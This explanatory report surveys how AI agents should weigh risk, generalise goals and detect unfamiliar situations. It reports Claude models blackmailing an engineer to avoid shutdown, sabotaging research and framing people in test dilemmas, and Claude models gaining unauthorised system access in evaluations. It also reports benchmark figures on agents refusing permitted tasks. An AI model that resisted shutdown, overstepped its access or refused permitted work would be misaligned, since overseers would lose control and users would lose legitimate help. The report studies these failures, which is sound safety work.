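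| System | Completed permitted tasks that looked risky | Acted safely on forbidden tasks that looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The uncensored version of Qwen completed far more of the permitted tasks than the other version but also did far more of the forbidden ones, which suggests that much of a model's safety comes from general caution. The trade-off varies between models, though, since Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed twice as many of the permitted ones.

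A model with a low completion rate may have lacked the skill to do the tasks rather than refused them. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a small model to correct an agent's reasoning just before each action. This raised GPT-5.5's completion rate on the risky-looking tasks to 57.8% and left its safety on the routine-looking ones at 99.5%, so many of its failures must have come from misjudging the task. However, GPT-5.5's safety across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

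*AgentBoundary* tests whether agents can tell what is permitted, rather than how much harm an action could do. But its risky-looking tasks were written to be as harmless as the ordinary ones, with more alarming wording. A model that grades harm by how alarming a request sounds would therefore get many grades wrong. Designers would do better to have the model check specific features, such as who receives a shipment and whether anyone can cancel it.

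### Three rules that disagree

Even with accurate grades, a designer still has to decide how cautious the agent should be. Suppose a drug runs short and the pharmacy has three plans. How many patients it can treat depends on whether the suppliers deliver.

| Plan | Patients treated | Average | Risk-averse score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order everything from a new supplier | 70% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | **70** | 49 | 0 |
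| Split the order between two suppliers | 90% chance of 70, otherwise 20 | 65 | **60.5** | 20 |
| Order nothing and ration the stock | 40 for certain | 40 | 40 | **40** |

An agent that maximises expected value orders everything from the new supplier, because that plan treats the most patients on average. Maximising expected value takes no account of how widely the outcomes vary.

A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The scores in the table follow an approach by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Each score is the value of the worst outcome plus the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. For the split order, that is 20 + 0.9² × 50 = 60.5, the highest of the three. Other formulas would penalise bad outcomes more or less heavily.

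The third rule, called maximin, considers only each plan's worst case, so the agent rations. Ignoring the probabilities is an advantage under Knightian uncertainty, when they aren't known. If the new supplier's true chance of delivering is 64% instead of 70%, ordering everything from it is no longer the best plan on average, and a pharmacy that has never dealt with the supplier could hardly tell 64% from 70%. But maximin can do badly on average. Compared with splitting the order, rationing treats 20 more patients if things go badly and 30 fewer if they go well, and the pharmacy thinks the good outcome is nine times as likely.

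### Whether worst-case rules forbid everything

A common objection to worst-case rules is that an agent that must never risk a disaster would have no permitted options. Almost any medical order could lead to a patient's death through some chain of accidents, and so could failing to place one. Maximin avoids this problem by choosing the option with the least bad worst case instead of banning options, but it cannot choose between options that have the same worst case.

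An agent following a worst-case rule can ask for help instead of refusing to act, but it may then ask all the time. Suppose again that a question costs $5 and the pharmacist catches every error. If the agent knows that its probability of error is at most 2%, it has to ask whenever more than $250 is at stake, since 2% of $250 is $5. If it can't rule out a probability of 100%, it has to ask whenever more than $5 is at stake, which covers nearly everything the pharmacy does. A worst-case rule is therefore practical only if the agent has some evidence about how bad things could plausibly be.

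Another solution is to restrict when the rule applies. The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to choose principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it suited only unusual situations in which the probabilities are untrustworthy, the other options risk outcomes that one could hardly accept, and the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The drug shortage fails the last condition, because treating 70 patients is much better than treating 40. Permanently deleting old patient records to save a little storage space meets all three if nobody knows whether a doctor will need them. Irreversible actions made up under 1% of the actions in Anthropic's sample, so a worst-case rule that covered only such cases would rarely interrupt an agent.

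### The moral proxy problem

The right amount of caution may also depend on whose decision it is. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team would certainly save one person. At the second, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the first, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral.

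The usual explanation of risk aversion is that each additional gain is worth less than the last. Someone who prefers a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300 may value the first £100 more than the next £200. This explanation does not apply to saving lives, because the third life saved is worth as much as the first. A person who chooses a certain rescue over a gamble that would save more people on average is therefore averse to the risk itself.

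Now suppose a designer has to set the policy for 100 such emergencies, all independent. The cautious policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Caution seemed reasonable in a single emergency, but over 100 of them it looks like a decision to let about 50 more people die.

Thoma gives a similar example with self-driving cars. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two. But over 100,000 such incidents, staying in the lane would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200.

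Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent acts on someone's behalf, and designers have to decide whether that is the individual user or whoever controls many agents at once, such as the designer or a regulator. They cannot choose both, because the two perspectives lead to different actions. One reason to take the user's perspective is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and users often feel responsible for what their agents do. But the designer is making thousands of decisions at once, and risk neutrality almost certainly leads to better results overall, which favours the designer's perspective. However, taking that perspective gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make for themselves.

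### Whose attitude to follow

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that how cautious an agent should be depends on its role. An agent that represents its user, for instance by writing emails in the user's name, should generally take risks as the user would. An agent that works more like a tool need not match any particular person's attitude to risk. Its developers can offer a few versions with different levels of caution, much as pension providers offer conservative and aggressive funds, and publish each version's track record. In both cases, Clatterbuck and colleagues would let developers rule out reckless settings, partly to protect people other than the user.

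Copying a user's attitude to risk is also difficult in practice. Clatterbuck and colleagues review experiments in which most people are risk-averse, but how averse they are varies with the situation and with how researchers measure it. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's choices between hypothetical gambles are a poor basis for training an agent, and that asking people how they feel about risk in general is cruder but more reliable.

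If the user's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver who finds the rear seat belts broken needs everyone's permission to set off without them, but not to arrive late because of the repair. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle covers the harm of exposing people to losses but ignores the harm of denying them gains, as when an overcautious financial adviser costs a client a good return. The objection applies to the pharmacy too, since patients who go untreated because the agent chose to ration would have a serious complaint.

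The distinction between representatives and tools does not fully settle the pharmacy's case, because the pharmacist uses the agent but the patients bear most of the risk. The pharmacist's own attitude to risk is a reasonable guide for spending the pharmacy's money, but not for deciding how much danger patients should face, which is better left to hospital policy or professional standards.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

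Thoma's argument for the designer's perspective assumes that the cases are independent, so that good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many of them. But copies of one AI model share training and often instructions, so if one copy misjudges a situation, the others probably will too. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that fast, numerous and correlated automated systems have already disrupted some markets, and that a few models may soon make decisions that millions of people used to make separately.

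Correlation between outcomes can undo much of the benefit of repetition. If all 100 rescues in Thoma's example succeed or fail together, the risky policy has an equal chance of saving 300 people or nobody. It still saves 150 on average, but the designer faces the same gamble as a single rescue centre, with a hundred times as many lives at stake. Even a correlation of 0.1 between rescues, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, raises the chance of saving fewer people than the cautious policy from under 0.5% to roughly 16%. Adding more rescues would barely reduce that chance.

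A shared error in the probabilities is worse, because it changes the average. Suppose the cars' software estimates a 0.1% chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes, but the true chance is 0.2%. Changing lanes 100,000 times then kills 400 people on average, compared with 300 for staying in the lane. Repetition makes the extra deaths more certain, because it averages out luck but not an error that every case shares.

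This does not show that a designer should be as cautious as a nervous user. All copies of an agent can also be too cautious at once, as GPT-5.5's were with permitted tasks that looked risky. But the case for risk neutrality is strongest when an agent's estimates have proved accurate in many separate, similar situations. The pharmacy can test its estimates this way for saline orders, but not for a drug's first shortage.

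## Why training data may not settle what to do in a new situation

Suppose a pharmacy's ordering agent learned its job from thousands of orders that pharmacists had approved, none of them placed during a shortage. Every order fits both the rule "keep the shelf full" and the rule "keep the patients treated". When a drug first runs short, the two rules call for different actions. An agent following the first would buy any similar product it could find, while an agent following the second would check which patients can safely take it. The old orders don't show which rule the agent learned or which one the pharmacists had in mind.

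### The argument from novelty

The general argument has five steps:

1. Many rules of conduct fit the same training data equally well.
2. Those rules can call for different actions in situations that the training did not cover.
3. An agent with a general job will sooner or later meet such situations.
4. If it acts alone there, it follows whichever rule it happened to learn, which may not be the one its designers intended.
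5. Where errors are irreparable, discovering the wrong rule by its results is too late.

If the argument is sound, an agent that meets a new situation with a risk of irreparable harm should either get information from outside its training before it acts or abstain.

The first two steps are partly a matter of counting. If ten situations are missing from the training data and each allows two possible actions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules that agree on every situation in the data but differ from one another in at least one of the other ten. The third step depends on the job, since an agent that only reorders saline might never meet a new situation.

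Plaut illustrates the problem with a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients. When the robot is put to use, the surface also holds a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data is compatible with all three. No amount of extra practice without a vase would show which is true.

A robot built on a language model would at least have been trained on text about vases and people who were upset when one broke. Plaut acknowledges that a situation missing from the later stages of a model's training may still be familiar from the large body of text it was first trained on. But this knowledge does not guarantee that the model will act well. Tang, Li and colleagues found that language models often take actions they can identify as risky.

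### The lava tile

The same problem can arise when a designer writes the goal down instead of teaching it by example. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, using a reward function, a formula that gives each kind of terrain a score. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The map where the robot is later used also contains 5% lava, which Alice never considered. Any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, so the robot's good behaviour there is no evidence that its score for lava is right.

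Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's formula as evidence of what she wants, instead of as the definition of it. They assume that a designer tends to write formulas that work well in the training world:

P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how good the resulting behaviour in the training world is by the designer's true standards, and β reflects the designer's skill. The training world contains no lava, so V is the same whether Alice would hate lava or love it. The robot therefore learns a lot about grass from her formula but stays uncertain about lava.

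The uncertainty is useful only if the robot accounts for it when planning. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, the direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava tile, and a detour takes 8 steps. Lava is equally likely to add 10 points or subtract 10.

| Choice | If lava adds 10 | If lava subtracts 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the direct route | 6 | −14 | −4 |
| Take the detour | −8 | −8 | −8 |
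| Ask Alice first, at a cost of 1 | 5 | −9 | −2 |

A robot that maximises its average score and cannot ask goes straight across the lava, because the two possible values cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst case, and in their simulations it learned to avoid lava even when the designer had given it no way to detect lava. They point out that such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Asking does best on average with these invented figures, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key.

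The method worked less well when software first sorted every tile into one of the known terrain types. It labelled some lava tiles as the target, which hid that they were new. The pharmacy could have the same trouble if its ordering system recorded every problem as a late delivery.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave an early demonstration of an agent learning the wrong rule. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. It learned by trial and error and was rewarded only for getting the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. According to Plaut, it got the coin roughly 95% of the time by the end of training. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the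 right-hand end, still dodging enemies. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same reward as going for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skill in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a loss of skill, which may lead to accidents. Goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous because the agent can pursue the wrong goal effectively.

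The success rate alone does not make the fault obvious. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way, and it still got the moved coin in 59% of levels. That was only slightly more often than a crude program that just ran and jumped to the right, which got the coin in 55.5% of levels because it was often in the program's path. The fault was clearer from watching the agent, which in one level jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

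In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They report that it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to find lines or yellow things, and the training was compatible with both.

The CoinRun agent's internal estimates were no better a guide to the goal. One part of the agent chose its moves and another estimated how much reward to expect. The estimate was highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, even though this took it away from the area with the highest estimated reward. The two parts had learned different rules from the same training, and neither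 had learned to get the coin.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

### Alternatives to asking

Designers can't avoid this problem by training a general agent on everything it might meet, partly because, as Plaut argues, the world keeps changing and the agent may face things that did not exist when its training ended. But the CoinRun results suggest that training doesn't need to cover everything, as long as it separates the intended rule from the other rules an agent is likely to learn.

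It is hard to know which other rules the training data needs to exclude. The CoinRun researchers knew that the coin was always at the right-hand end because they had put it there. The pharmacy's managers may not know that their records fail to separate full shelves from treated patients. Tasks also differ in how much variety the data needs. In a maze where Langosco and colleagues had always put the goal in the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until they varied the goal's position across quite a large area.

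Plaut's coffee robot has no way to work out the value of a vase from its training, so training data alone cannot guarantee that even a very good system will always generalise correctly. This does not show that mistakes will be common. Every learning method favours some rules over others, often the simpler ones, and the favoured rule may be the one people want. Langosco and colleagues hold that, where training leaves the goal open, failure is unavoidable only if the rules the method favours do not match the designers' intentions. In CoinRun they did not match, apparently because going right is easier to learn than finding a coin. Experiments are needed to find out how often they match elsewhere.

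The remaining alternative is to supervise the agent constantly. Plaut objects that people cannot watch every action of a growing number of agents, and that they may react too slowly. An AI supervisor would be faster but could misgeneralise too. The objection to human supervisors is strong for routine work and weaker for rare, slow decisions. A pharmacist could easily review every substitute drug, since shortages are infrequent. The objection to AI supervisors is most convincing when the supervisor and the agent share their training, because both are then likely to fail in the same situations.

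Plaut prefers agents that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help, so that one person can supervise many of them. Unlike constant supervision, this fails when an agent doesn't notice that a situation is new, and methods for noticing have had only moderate success in the game CoinRun. It also relies on the agent to report its uncertainty honestly. Plaut accepts that an agent with bad goals might not, and therefore proposes asking for help as part of training rather than as a way to catch an agent that has already gone wrong.

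### New answers that a computer can check

AI systems have also solved some problems whose solutions could not have been in their training data. In 2026 they proved several mathematical conjectures that had been open for years, in some cases with proofs written so that a computer could check every step.

This was real generalisation, because a checker can only reject bad proofs and a random search would never have found a good one. But new situations are dangerous for an agent when the standard of success changes or mistakes do lasting harm. Neither problem arises in mathematics, where each step has to follow from earlier ones whether the theorem is old or new, and a model whose attempt fails can try again. Such proofs therefore show that AI can find a right answer in a new situation when it has a reliable check and as many attempts as it needs. They are much weaker evidence about whether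 its first answer would be right, which is what matters when an agent acts alone and cannot undo the result.

New tasks differ widely in what would reveal a mistake, and when.

| New task | What would reveal a mistake | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prove an open conjecture | A computer check of every step | Before anyone relies on the proof |
| Sort stock records in a new format | A comparison with the original files | Before anyone uses the records |
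| Choose a substitute drug | The patients' reactions | After they have taken it |
| Decide who gets a scarce drug | Perhaps nothing | Perhaps never |

The last task is different because no experiment can establish how much a vase matters or which patient should go without. Evidence will probably contradict a false belief about which drug works at some point, but people may still disagree about these choices once they know all the results. Good performance in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that a model will make such choices as people would want.

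Checks also cover only what somebody thought to specify. An agent tidying the pharmacy's database could pass every test of the stock totals and still delete notes that no test covers. When a check covers the possible harm and runs before the action takes effect, an agent can safely do a lot of unfamiliar work alone.

### Making goals generalise

Armstrong and colleagues argue that designers can also make an agent extend an incomplete goal correctly to new situations. They tested a proprietary algorithm called ACE on CoinRun. After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved and it received no reward. ACE compared images saved from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidates for the true goal, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. The agent could then pursue both,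 or show a person an image of each and let them choose.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Only runs and jumps to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The experiment weakens the fourth step of the argument from novelty. An agent does not have to follow whichever rule it learned, because it can look for other rules that fit its training and notice where they disagree. The improvement is substantial, but 71.7% is well below the roughly 95% that an ordinary agent achieves when the coin is in its usual place.

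However, the best result needed a person's answer, so it supports asking good questions more than acting alone. The person only had to choose once between two images, and that choice was enough for all the levels that followed. Armstrong and colleagues expect an agent will eventually be able to make the choice itself, but they leave that to later work.

Pursuing both goals improved the result without human help, but an agent can do this only when the goals are compatible. The CoinRun agent could collect the coin and then carry on to the right, but a coffee robot cannot both break a vase and leave it whole. A drug shortage would also involve many more than two candidate goals, and an algorithm might not propose the right one.

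### What a person adds

People lack experience of new situations too. No pharmacist has dealt with a shortage of this drug before, so it is fair to ask why a pharmacist would decide any better than the agent.

Training data may not settle what to do because it can leave out relevant facts, which somebody often knows. The owner of a vase knows whether it is an heirloom or was about to be thrown away. A pharmacist may remember that one ward has a private reserve of a drug, or can ask a doctor why a patient was taken off the obvious substitute last year. The agent should first check any files that could contain such facts, but much of what people know about their workplace is not in any file.

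Another reason applies when the question is about what people want. The owner of the vase can say whether the robot may break it without any experience of coffee robots. The robot could only predict the owner's answer, which largely settles the matter. Similarly, the person who picked an image for the CoinRun agent needed only to know what the game was for, not to be good at it.

People's mistakes are also more varied than those of an agent's identical copies, so fewer pharmacies would make the same bad choice.

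Consulting a person helps less when nobody knows the relevant fact, such as whether two drugs that have never been combined will interact. A pharmacist would also be guessing, but could still decide whether the risk is worth taking or find a way to reduce it, for example by borrowing stock from another hospital or starting with one closely monitored patient.

### How far alignment training carries over

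CoinRun agents are far smaller than language models, and Plaut knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models. The closest evidence comes from work on alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

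They concluded that the models' training had left a gap, because nearly all of the training in harmless behaviour had consisted of chats without tools, while in the dilemmas the model was acting as an agent. It seemed to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about hostile AIs. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This roughly fits the argument from novelty, since good behaviour in chats had not settled how the model would behave as an agent.

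Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of further training and tested how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the amount of training in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
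| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it, so the data looked much less like the tests. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that resembled the tests. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits.

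These results support the first two steps of the argument in a language model, since two kinds of training led to nearly the same behaviour on the tests but different behaviour elsewhere. But they show that developers can influence which rule a model learns. The quality of the example answers mattered especially. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

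It is unclear how far the good behaviour extends. The researchers compared the test scores of many versions of the training data, so the winning version may have scored well partly because it was selected using those tests. They also acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over and some does not. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement in a statement of research plans, so it carries less weight than an experiment on any particular method.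 It still carries some weight, because the team has investigated misbehaviour in newer and more capable models and the remark is critical of the company's own work.

Incidents outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, after a configuration error had given them access to the internet. Anthropic attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two flaws in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both flaws in earlier reports on its models, so the incidents are weak evidence that good behaviour failed because the situation was unexpected.

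In the experiments, two variants of Claude looked about equally safe on tests that resembled one model's training, and only a broader assessment showed a difference between them. A developer deciding how much autonomy to give an agent in unfamiliar work should therefore test it on situations as different as possible from those it trained on.

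## How an agent can tell that a situation is unfamiliar

To ask for help in an unfamiliar situation, an agent needs some measurable sign that the situation is unfamiliar. Researchers mostly use four signals: the probability a model gives its top choice, disagreement among several models or repeated samples, the situation's distance from the training examples, and the confidence the model states in words. Distance measures unfamiliarity directly, while the other three measure uncertainty, which often accompanies it.

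### Four signals and how they fail

When a model chooses among a fixed set of options, it gives each one a probability, and the highest of these is the simplest signal of whether the situation is familiar. If the pharmacy's agent gives one supplier 97%, it places the order, and if its two best candidates get 50% and 45%, it asks before ordering. The signal takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. It fails when the agent is confident for a reason that no longer holds. If the cheapest supplier was the right choice in every training example, the agent will probably favour it just as strongly after the supplier has changed its product.

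Confidence is also hard to measure when a model writes free text, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, which makes a long answer look less likely than a short one. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) avoid this by having a language model list four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adding E for "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability of each letter is its confidence in that step. GPT-3.5 was still biased towards some letters, favouring D and E over A and B.

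To measure disagreement, a developer trains several models on the same data, or asks one model the same question several times, and counts how many of the answers match. This suits new situations well, because models that learned different rules from the same data should disagree where those rules give different answers. But the models may all have learned the same wrong rule. For example, several CoinRun agents that had each learned to run to the right would agree with one another even when the coin was in the middle of the level. Ren and colleagues queried a language model 20 times per decision, with different examples in the prompt each time, and in some scenarios it never chose the correct option. The method also took 20 times as much computing.

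A novelty detector compares a new situation with the training examples. Deep SVDD, a standard detector, trains a neural network to map those examples into a small region, then scores a new one by its distance from the centre. The score does not depend on the agent's confidence, but the detector may measure the wrong differences. Plaut gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot over 3 mm, a detector that treated size as a single number would still place a 3.1 mm spot close to a 3 mm one. In the pharmacy, a new file format might get a very high novelty score, while a one-digit change in a product code that doubles the strength of a tablet might barely affect the score.

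Finally, a developer can ask the model how sure it is, even when the company behind the model does not disclose its probabilities. Ren and colleagues had a model answer "certain" or "uncertain". This worked fairly well at some success rates, but the user could not choose to accept more questions in exchange for fewer errors, or the reverse. Asking the model itself to list the plausible options did worst of the methods they compared.

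### Conformal prediction

Each signal needs a cutoff. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past cases to set a cutoff that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. Ren and colleagues applied it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model, which they believe was the first of its kind.

Suppose the pharmacy wants its agent to fill at least 80% of the wards' requests correctly, and a pharmacist has recorded the right answer to nine past requests. The agent gave those right answers the following probabilities:

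95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30%, 10%

Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the agent assigned to the right answer, so a high score means that the agent thought the right answer unlikely. With N cases and an allowed error rate of ε, the method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For nine cases and an error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. The agent therefore keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 30%. It acts if exactly one option remains and asks otherwise.

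| New request | Agent's probabilities | Options kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More saline" | 1-litre bags 80%, half-litre bags 15%, other 5% | 1 | Order the 1-litre bags |
| "More insulin pens" | Rapid-acting 50%, long-acting 40%, other 10% | 2 | Ask which of the two |
| "Supplies for the new clinic" | Four options at 25% each | 0 | Ask what the clinic needs |

If the new request comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the cut keeps the right option. If the pharmacist always answers correctly, the agent goes wrong only when the cut has removed the right option, which happens at most 20% of the time.

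The argument holds even if the agent's probabilities are inaccurate. A poorly calibrated model just asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time with GPT-3.5, about the same as with Google's PaLM 2, but it asked for help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5, compared with 67% with PaLM 2.

In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. Ren and colleagues set a target success rate of 75%, and the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% when it could not ask questions. But it asked at least one question in 92% of trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by fine-tuning the planning model to leave fewer options to choose between.

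The guarantee also holds only on average. An agent that handles every routine request correctly and every drug shortage wrongly meets an 80% target as long as shortages make up less than a fifth of its work. A designer can set a stricter target for high-stakes decisions, but each target requires its own set of past cases, and a strict target requires many. With fewer than 999 cases, the method can guarantee 99.9% success only by keeping every option, which means the agent always asks. Matching the 0.005% asking threshold for the pharmacy's $100,000 decision would take about 20,000 cases.

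### When new cases differ from the old ones

The guarantee from conformal prediction depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases, the past cases used to set the cutoff. It is weakest in unfamiliar situations, where the agent most needs it. In the first shortage of a drug, for example, the agent might assign 95% probability to the usual product and 2% to the right substitute. Only the usual product would pass the cutoff, so the agent would order it without asking.

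In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) try to fix this by giving more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. They convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. Old prompts that the classifier tends to misclassify as new get a high weight.

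Suppose the two requests that the pharmacy's agent found hardest get a weight of 3 because they resemble the new work, and the other seven get a weight of 1. The method also counts the new request, at the highest weight, so the total is 7 + 6 + 3 = 16. The cutoff must cover 80% of 16, or 12.8. The seven easiest cases contribute 7, the eighth brings the sum to 10 and the ninth to 13, so the cutoff moves to the ninth case and falls from 30% to 10%. The agent would now also ask about the saline, because half-litre bags had a probability of 15%, which is above the new cutoff.

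On a standard set of multiple-choice questions, Lin and colleagues' method kept the right answer among its options more reliably than the ordinary version did, especially when the new subject was very different from the old ones. But the method needs a batch of prompts, answered or not, from the new kind of work, and a pharmacy facing its first shortage has no such batch. Reweighting old answers also helps little if the right answer to the same request has changed.

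When no old case resembles the new ones, an earlier version of the weighting keeps every possible answer in the set. Lin and colleagues treat this as a defect because such a set gives the user no information, and they limit the weight of the new request to prevent it. But an agent that can ask questions would respond to such a set by asking one, which is sensible in a wholly new situation.

Other researchers use robust conformal prediction, which generally protects against any shift up to a size chosen in advance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) and *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) apply it to planning. The designer still has to guess how large the shift will be, and allowing for a larger one makes the agent ask more questions.

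Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, propose sending a decision to a person when uncertainty is high, whatever the decision's usual risk level. For example, a drug manufacturer's agent might be unsure how serious a defect is because it has seen few defects of that type. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it works only if the agent's uncertainty rises for rare types of defect.

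### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these signals in the video game CoinRun, on an agent that had learned to run right rather than reach the coin. The agent played 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. At each step, it could either make its own move or have a mentor, a second agent that had practised on such levels, choose one.

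Trinh and colleagues tried five rules that used the agent's probabilities to decide when it should ask for help, such as when the probability of its top choice fell below a cutoff. All five did better than no help, and none was clearly better than the others. But they did worse than asking the same number of questions at random moments. The agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. It mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found nothing there.

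A novelty detector applied to the screen image did only slightly better than the probability rules, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. A detector applied to the agent's internal features did about as well as asking at random, but the questions it triggered had no apparent connection to the coin.

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more by trial and error on the test levels, which a real developer could not do. Both did far better than every other method. With the rule that used the screen image, the agent asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule that used only the agent's internal features, it asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and had apparently learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude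 that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If so, no signal based on those features could have detected that the coin had moved.

A follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarises, changed the form of help so that once the agent asked for it, the mentor kept control for the rest of the level.

| | Trinh and colleagues | Czempin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How long the mentor helps | One move | Rest of the level |
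| Asking at random at each step | Better than the probability rules | One of the two best methods |
| Asking when the top probability is low | Worse than random asking | One of the two best methods |
| Novelty detector | At best level with random asking | No better than random asking |
| Disagreement among several models | Not tested | No better than random asking |

In the last two rows, from the follow-up, "random asking" means deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand the level over to the mentor. The probability rule may have improved because help lasted longer. One good move does little for an agent that asks when it is already at the wall, but a mentor who takes over can walk back to the coin.

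Asking at random at each step works because the longer a level goes on, the more likely the agent is to have asked, so in effect it asks when the task is taking too long. Similarly, the pharmacy could have its agent ask when an order that normally takes a minute has taken an hour. But as Plaut points out, the rule succeeds in CoinRun only because running to the wall does no harm. It would not help if an agent placed a dangerous order within seconds.

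Plaut calls every method's success moderate at best. He suspects that established detectors fail because a small object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually study. These results come from only one game, but *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control in 19 simulated environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy.

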